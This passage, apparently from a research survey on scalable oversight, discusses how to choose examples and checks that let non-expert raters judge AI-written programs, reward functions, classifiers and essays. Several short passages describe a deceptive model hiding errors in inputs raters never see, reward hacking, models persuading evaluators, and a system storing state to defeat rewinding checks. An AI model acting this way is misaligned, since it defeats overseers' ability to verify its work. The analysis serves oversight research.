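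Security problems are harder to show with examples. A program that inserts whatever a visitor types directly into an SQL query works for the name "Ana", but a visitor who types a fragment of SQL may be able to read or delete other people's data. An example could reveal the flaw, but a non-expert wouldn't know to ask for one. Valentin and colleagues cite a study in which 40% of about 1,700 model-written programs for high-risk situations contained vulnerabilities.

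Side effects are changes that a program makes besides returning a result. For example, a program might calculate the right average and also delete the records it used. Zhong and colleagues note that a "result" could include changes to files or a database, so a rater could compare the records before and after the program runs. This would reveal the deletion, but not whether the program had also sent the records to another computer. *DualGauge* (2025), a system that tests code for security and function, records which statements run as well as the final output. Such a record could help a specialist or another program, but not most non-experts.

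### Errors on inputs that nobody sees

Suppose a payroll program pays everyone correctly except employee 48213, who gets double. If that number appears in one random table in a million, there is about a 0.1% chance that a test of 1,000 tables will include it. APEL would be even less likely to show the number if it wasn't in the sample database that supplies APEL's cell values.

If another candidate lacks this exception, better search can help. A bounded equivalence check considers every possible employee number, so it can find the difference in a one-row table. Another option is *coverage-guided fuzzing*, which favours random inputs that reach parts of the program's code that earlier inputs did not. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (Ouyang and Chen, 2026) uses it to compare candidate programs and select one without further calls to a language model.

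Suppose the program makes the error only when a company has more than 500 employees. A check limited to small tables will miss it, and a rater couldn't verify 500 salaries anyway. If all the candidate programs make the same error, comparing them won't reveal it, however large the table is.

Training that rewards a model for passing small checks doesn't penalize errors on large inputs, so the model can make such errors without intending to deceive anyone. The models in Wen and colleagues' experiments similarly learned to pass easy tests. A model that did intend to deceive its raters, and knew they would only see tables of up to 30 rows, could confine its errors to larger tables. More answers about small tables would then make people more confident in the program without making it any safer.

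### Can a language model answer instead?

A language model can read a table of 500 rows without losing concentration, which makes it an appealing substitute for the rater. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had Codex write both the programs and the tests. For each HumanEval problem, it wrote 100 programs and up to 500 tests, each pairing an input with the output Codex predicted. CodeT groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. Two programs that pass the same three tests score 6, while a single program that passes four tests scores 4.

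The selected program was correct for 65.8% of the problems, compared with 47.0% for a single program from the same model. On CodeContests, a set of much harder competition problems, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

CodeT assumes that the programs and tests are independent and that wrong programs rarely agree by chance. Both assumptions fail when the model misunderstands the problem. With a weaker version of Codex, CodeT did not rank a correct program first on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, even though the model had written one for each of the 53. The researchers attributed about 80% of these cases to the model misunderstanding the problem description.

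In one problem, the program had to sort a list in ascending order if the sum of its first and last values was odd, and in descending order if it was even. The description gave the sum as "sum(first index value, last index value)", and the top-ranked programs added up the whole list. For the list 3, 1, 2, the right sum is 5 and the right result is 1, 2, 3, but these programs get 6 and return 3, 2, 1. Asking the person who wrote the description which values to add would have prevented the error.

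*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) builds on this approach by training models to write better tests. It notes that selecting programs this way is useful only if the tests are correct enough and distinguish the candidates well enough.

*S\*: Test Time Scaling for Code Generation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, S\*, that is closer to APEL because the model judges results instead of predicting them. The model writes 16 programs and revises them for up to two rounds, using the few tests that come with the problem. S\* then groups the programs by their outputs on some generated inputs. For each pair of groups, a model writes inputs meant to distinguish them, a computer runs one program from each group on those inputs, and the model picks the better program after seeing the outputs. S\* takes its final program from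 the group with the most wins.

To compare ways of selecting a program, Li and colleagues used four models and recent competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench, with eight programs per problem. All four methods first removed programs that failed the supplied tests. The average accuracy was:

| How the program was selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 53.8% |
| By the number of model-written tests passed | 55.3% |
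| By a model comparing the programs | 55.7% |
| By a model comparing results on distinguishing inputs | 57.5% |

The paper reports an average of 53.1% for model-written tests and concludes that they did not help, but its four individual results average 55.3%. Distinguishing inputs did best with every model, though the average lead was under two points and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

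A lack of correct candidates also limited S\*. On CodeContests, S\* with OpenAI's o1-mini solved 48.5% of the problems, while perfect selection from the same programs would have solved 58.2%. S\* therefore missed an available correct program on about 10% of the problems and had no correct program to choose on about 42%. These models are now old, so the proportions may have changed.

### What a second model can and cannot settle

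A different model may catch mistakes that the seed model can't see in its own work. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested this on general knowledge and arithmetic questions. One model answers, and a second reads the answer without writing one of its own. For each *token* (a word or part of a word), they record the probability $p_t$ that the second model gave it. Their main measure, cross-model perplexity, is

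$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right)$$

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. If the second model gave every token a probability of 50%, the score is 2. If it gave every token 1%, the score is 100, which suggests an error. In their illustration, one model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second gives "1942" a low probability.

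On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, a wrong answer had a higher score than a right one 73% of the time, averaged over 15 pairs of models. The rate was 59% when using the first model's own uncertainty and would be 50% for guessing. Pairs of similar-sized models from different families did as well as pairs with a much stronger second model. On trivia questions, a stronger second model helped more, probably because it had learned facts that the first had not.

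For one pair of models on the trivia questions, the figure was 42%, worse than chance. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to the models sharing gaps in knowledge. On arithmetic problems, the average was 62%, but having the second model solve the problem itself and comparing the answers achieved 90%. Solving the problem again takes more computing, but it is closer to what a rater does with a table. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers left code generation to future work.

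A second model's approval is less reassuring when it shares the first model's errors, as is also true of human raters. Suppose a program has a 20% chance of being wrong and the second model accepts every correct program. If it also accepts 10% of wrong programs, its approval reduces the chance of an error to 2.4%. If it accepts 70% of them because it makes the same mistakes as the first model, the chance falls only to 15%.

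If the intended result is clear, a second model can catch a program that miscounts, handles a tie badly or crashes on an empty table. But even a perfect programmer may have no way to know what the requester wants if the request is ambiguous. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, without any number that appeared twice.

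Models can help by finding this ambiguity, writing a short example that shows it, and guessing which reading is more common. But if ten models all keep one copy of each number, someone who wanted 1, 3, 4 will still get the wrong program.

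## Does the approach work for outputs that are not programs?

A database query is a general rule. A computer can run it on any number of tables at almost no cost and can tell whether two queries have returned the same result, so the rater only has to know the right result for one small table. Other outputs share some of these properties:

| Output | What can vary | Who applies it to a case | What the rater judges |
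|---|---|---|---|
| Query or other program | The input | A computer | The result |
| Reward function | The situation | A computer | The behaviour that scores highest |
| Classifier | The item to classify | A computer | The label |
| Description of a set of texts | The text | A person or a language model | Whether the description fits |
| Single essay or answer | Nothing | Nobody | The whole text, often next to another |

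### Reward functions

Few people could judge a reward function by reading its formula, but a computer can find the behaviour that the function scores highest in a given situation, and people can judge that behaviour.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a train is heading towards people and the driver can divert it to another track. Suppose that one candidate reward function counts only deaths, while the other never allows the driver to steer the train into anyone. With illustrative numbers, they behave as follows:

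| People on current track | People on other track | Counts deaths | Never steers into anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | divert | divert |
| 1 | 5 | stay | stay |
| 5 | 1 | divert | stay |

Only the third situation is a distinguishing example.

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare two movements, such as two ways of driving a car. Their program constructs the movements within the limits of how a car can move, and picks each pair by volume removal, a rule that Bıyık and colleagues later found to be flawed. In a driving task, the method found the desired reward function faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new movements. They then ran a study with real users.

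A comparison between two movements yields at most one bit of information, so comparisons are a slow way to learn a complicated reward function. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, therefore combine comparisons with demonstrations of the desired behaviour. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds questions about individual features of the behaviour, which was faster in simulation than using comparisons alone.

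### Choosing between reward functions

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) have the designer of an AI agent choose between reward functions by looking at what each would make the agent do. In their example, Alice wants an agent to book flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The prices below come from their example, and the other details are illustrative:

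| Price | Stop | Overnight | True cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | no | yes | 10 |
| $6 | yes | yes | 14 |
| $8 | yes | no | 13 |

Alice first tells the agent to minimise the price. It picks the $6 flight, so she adds a penalty of 5 for stops. The agent then picks the $7 flight, which is the right choice, and she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten the penalty for overnight flights, so the agent may later book one to save a dollar.

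To find the missing penalty, the program offers Alice two reward functions that both ignore stops. One depends only on price and picks the $6 flight. The other also penalises overnight flights by 3 and picks the $8 flight. Neither is her favourite, but she prefers the $8 flight, so the program infers that she would pay more than $2 to avoid flying overnight.

APEL changes the table, whereas this method keeps the same list of flights and changes which reward functions it offers. It therefore can't learn about a feature that is missing from the list. If none of the flights were overnight, it could learn nothing about the overnight penalty from Alice's choices. Mindermann and colleagues suggest solving this by designing new environments, which would be like building a new table.

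Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flights with 20 features and on a navigation task, usually with a million possible reward functions. In new environments, agents performed much better after 20 chosen questions than after 20 random ones. The advantage grew over time because random questions rarely addressed the remaining uncertainty. A simulated designer gave all the answers, using the same error model as the program that chose the questions. They left tests with people to future work.

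In one experiment, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the program considered only functions that added separate features together, so the right function was not among its candidates. The program's entropy became low, yet the agent performed badly in new environments.

### Inventing situations to ask about

Reddy and colleagues' method, ReQueST, creates short clips of behaviour that has never happened. It first learns a model of how the environment works, then uses it to generate clips for the user, who labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It creates four kinds of clip:

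- clips on which several reward models disagree most
- clips that the current reward model scores highest
- clips that it scores lowest
- clips that are unlike any the user has labelled

The highest-scoring clips can expose *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score without doing what the user wants. Looking for clips on which the reward models disagree could miss this, because they may all overrate the same bad behaviour.

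In one navigation task, the agent started far from a trap during training but close to it during testing. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position in the test data without visiting any of them. Agents trained on ordinary clips from the training environment failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that ordinary clips would rarely show the trap, which makes a large gap unsurprising.

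A fairer test compared the chosen clips with random ones from the same learned model of the environment. The chosen clips led to much better driving in a car-racing game. In navigation and handwritten digit recognition, they reduced the number of labels needed.

The program also has to balance how informative a clip is against how realistic it looks. It picks the clip τ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

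where J(τ) is the score for one of the four kinds of clip, p(τ) is how likely the clip is under the learned model, and λ is the weight on realism. Car racing went best with fully realistic clips, navigation with no weight on realism, and digits with a setting in between. But simulated users gave all the labels, so these experiments can't show how strange a clip has to look before it confuses a person.

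*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with paid contractors. The task was to collect apples in a 3D world, in one version near the edge of a cliff. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring so that the program could learn how the world behaved. For each of 500 random clips, a contractor then drew a curve showing how good each moment was. The program used these curves to create 200 more clips, half with high predicted rewards and half with low ones, and a contractor rated those too.

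In the cliff world, the agent trained with ReQueST collected two of the three apples on average, while an agent moving randomly collected one. An agent trained by ordinary trial and error collected all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST reduced falls by a factor of 3 to 20, and the remaining falls during training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring.

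This shows that people can give useful answers about invented behaviour. It doesn't show how much choosing the clips helped, because the main experiments did not compare the 200 chosen clips with 200 more random ones. However, one result suggests that random clips can be wasteful. In a version where contractors only labelled particular events, about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, and the resulting agent barely managed to eat one.

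Rahtz and colleagues also point out that the method needs people who can recognise unsafe behaviour. A future system might interfere with its own reward signal in a way that a person watching a clip would not notice.

### Classifiers

A classifier labels items, for example by marking an email as spam. Like a query, it is a rule that a computer can apply to any number of cases, and a non-expert can often judge whether a label is correct.

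*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) tested whether people without machine-learning expertise could choose the better of two classifiers. Both decided whether a text was about Christianity or atheism, and both had learned from online newsgroup posts. One had picked up irrelevant clues from the message headers. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. For the other classifier, the researchers had removed many such clues from the training data. Their accuracy was:

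| | Newsgroup posts | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Classifier trained on cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who compared them only on newsgroup posts would pick the one that did worse on websites.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, with 100 people in each condition. They saw six documents, along with up to six words that explained each classifier's decision, and chose the classifier that they thought would work better in the real world. A program selected the documents either at random or for *coverage*, meaning that the explanations should include as many of the important words as possible. If $I_j$ is the importance of word j, the coverage of a set of documents V is

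$$c(V) = \sum_{j \text{ in some explanation in } V} I_j$$

A second document explained by the same words as the first adds nothing to coverage. Participants usually chose the better classifier in every condition, but did so considerably more often when the program selected documents for coverage.

This supports selecting examples carefully, but the participants also saw explanations. They could tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion without knowing whether the classifier had labelled the document correctly. The study doesn't show that they would have done as well by judging the labels alone.

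Choosing documents on which the classifiers disagree could have misled raters. With only two possible labels, exactly one classifier is right whenever they disagree. On newsgroup posts, that is usually the original classifier because it is more accurate there. A rater who labelled such posts perfectly would therefore tend to select the original classifier, while a rater who labelled websites would tend to select the other one.

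When both candidates make mistakes, the rater has to find the one that makes fewer, so the examples must resemble the cases the candidates would handle in use. Database queries rarely have this problem, because a correct query returns the right result on every possible table. One reliable answer can therefore rule out a wrong query, even if the table is unusual.

### Descriptions of data

The output can also be a rule written as a sentence. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) presents a system that takes two collections of text and looks for a description that is true more often of one than of the other. The system could, for example, describe how public opinion on Twitter changed between two years. The aim is to find patterns that people would miss because they can't read thousands of texts.

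Suppose the collections are customer complaints from last year and this year, and the proposed description of this year's complaints is "mentions a late delivery". Anyone can check whether this is true of a particular complaint. But a computer can't run the description like a query, so a person or a language model has to apply it to each text and may interpret it differently each time. For example, it's unclear whether a parcel that arrived on the right day but after the promised hour counts as late.

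A single complaint also can't show whether the description is correct, because the claim is about how often the description applies. Suppose it applies to 60% of this year's complaints and 50% of last year's. With a random sample of 100 complaints from each year, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a checker could easily miss the real 10-point difference. With 1,000 from each year, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

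Distinguishing examples can still help someone choose between two descriptions. If the alternatives are "mentions a late delivery" and "mentions a delivery problem", a complaint about a broken parcel fits only the second. The program can then compare how common such complaints, where the descriptions differ, are in each year. The rater decides what each description covers, since the date already shows which collection a complaint belongs to.

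### Single essays and answers

An essay has no inputs to vary, so a reader can't test the whole essay on a small example, as they could a program. They can still check its facts one at a time.

The computer also can't group essays as easily as it groups queries by their results, because it is hard to tell whether two essays are "the same". In *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare a language model's outputs, participants had no shared idea of what made texts similar. One wondered whether stories with different plots were similar if they were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Some needed to read only a handful of outputs to judge how varied they were, while others needed hundreds.

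Developers can still choose which essays people compare. They use the answers to train a *reward model*, which predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. A comparison is then informative in the usual active-learning sense if it improves the model's predictions about other essays.

One way to choose comparisons is to train several reward models and look for pairs on which they disagree. Suppose four models estimate the probability that people will prefer the first essay in each pair:

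| Pair | Four estimates | Average | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 95%, 95%, 90%, 90% | 92.5% | 0.01 |

The gain comes from the formula for a fallible rater, with the four models as equally likely candidates. All four models put pair 1 at about 50%, so asking about it would not show which model is better. An answer about pair 2 would favour two of the models over the other two. A rule that only looked for averages near 50% would treat the two pairs the same.

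According to Mindermann and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues were already asking about uncertain pairs in 2017, when they learned reward functions from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours.

Developers often collect many comparisons at once, but the most uncertain pairs may all be uncertain for the same reason. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik and Sadigh (2024) choose each batch as a set, using a *determinantal point process*, a mathematical model that favours sets of dissimilar items. They developed the method for robots, and their results suggest that it can learn from few comparisons without taking long to choose them.

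These methods might not work as well for essays. The evidence for ReQueST and Mindermann and colleagues' method comes from navigation, cars, flights and images of digits, mostly with simulated answers. A simulated user can compare two movements with a formula, but there is no formula for deciding which of two essays is better. Reward models may also disagree about things that people disagree about, in which case more answers won't resolve the disagreement.

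Raters may also find the chosen pairs too hard to judge, a risk that Bıyık and colleagues raise for robots. Or they may be convinced by an essay that is persuasive but wrong, like the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

Reward models can also agree because they share an error. If people in the training data usually preferred longer essays, all four models may overrate length, and the pairs they disagree about may not reveal it. A possible remedy, modeled on ReQueST's second kind of clip, is to show people the essays that the reward model rates highest. A rater might then see that the top essays are merely long. But the rater still has to judge a whole essay, a difficulty that small tables avoid.

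### Answers that no one person can judge

Some questions need knowledge from several fields. A patient's symptoms might point to a problem with the heart, lungs, nerves or stomach, and a single specialist may not be able to make the diagnosis. But a cardiologist can often rule out a heart problem.

In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to measure a model's accuracy from specialists' partial answers. Each possible answer to a question falls in a different specialist's field. A randomly chosen specialist says whether the correct answer is in their field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one option.

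Suppose the program has collected many "no" answers. Let A be the model's accuracy and q the share of these questions on which the model did not choose the option that the specialist ruled out. If the model is right, it can't have chosen that option. If it is wrong, it avoids the option with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). So

$$q = A + (1-A)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

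With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

This method needs more answers, because ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one. To be as precise as n correct answers, it needs

$$\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right) n$$

A "no" answer rules out only one option, so estimating a model's accuracy as precisely as with ordinary labels takes more of them. It takes about 3.9 times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy. In a test on Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the model's accuracy was about 20%. The estimate from "no" answers had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, compared with 7 for ordinary labels, even with 15 times as many "no" answers.

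The method did better on medical abstracts. Accuracy was 68.8% with "no" answers, 70.4% with ordinary labels, and 69.7% with a weighted combination of the two, which varied the least. But no specialists took part in any of these tests. Yin and colleagues generated the answers from known correct labels, so the results don't account for mistakes, uncertainty or overlap between specialties.

Choosing specialists at random makes the formula valid and lets the same answers score any number of models. To check one model's answer, it is more direct to ask the specialist in the area given in that answer. If the model's answer is that the problem is the heart, the cardiologist can say whether that is right, which is as useful for scoring that model as an ordinary label.

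If the aim is to find the diagnosis, we can use information gain to choose which specialist to ask. Suppose the problem has a 50% chance of being in the heart, 30% in the lungs, 15% in the nerves and 5% in the stomach. If the specialists are reliable, asking the cardiologist yields 1 bit of information, while asking a specialist picked at random yields 0.69 bits on average.

### Checking a random sample

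Sometimes an output depends on so many small judgements that people can check only a few of them. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, propose a method in which an AI system claims an answer for every small judgement as well as for the final result. A mathematical proof procedure checks that the claimed judgements lead to that result. A person or a weaker model then checks a random sample of the judgements.

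The verifier repeatedly returns the AI system to an earlier saved state. This erases the later questions from the system's memory, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. The protection fails if the system can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't reset.

Suppose the output is the majority view in 10,000 yes-or-no judgements, of which 6,000 should be "yes". To make "no" the majority, the system has to get more than 1,000 judgements wrong. A random sample of 30 will then include at least one wrong judgement about 96% of the time. Guan and colleagues tested the method using an image classifier instead of people to make the judgements. The verifier typically checked about 76 judgements, although the largest computation contained 67 million.

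A random sample is less informative than a well-chosen one if the errors are unintentional and the program can identify where they are likely to be. But a dishonest system can't predict which judgements will be in a random sample, so it can't put its errors where they are sure to be missed. Random sampling works only if a few wrong judgements can't change the result. For the question "Did the company break any of these 10,000 rules?", a single wrong judgement could change the answer from yes to no, and a sample of 30 would miss it 99.7% of the time.
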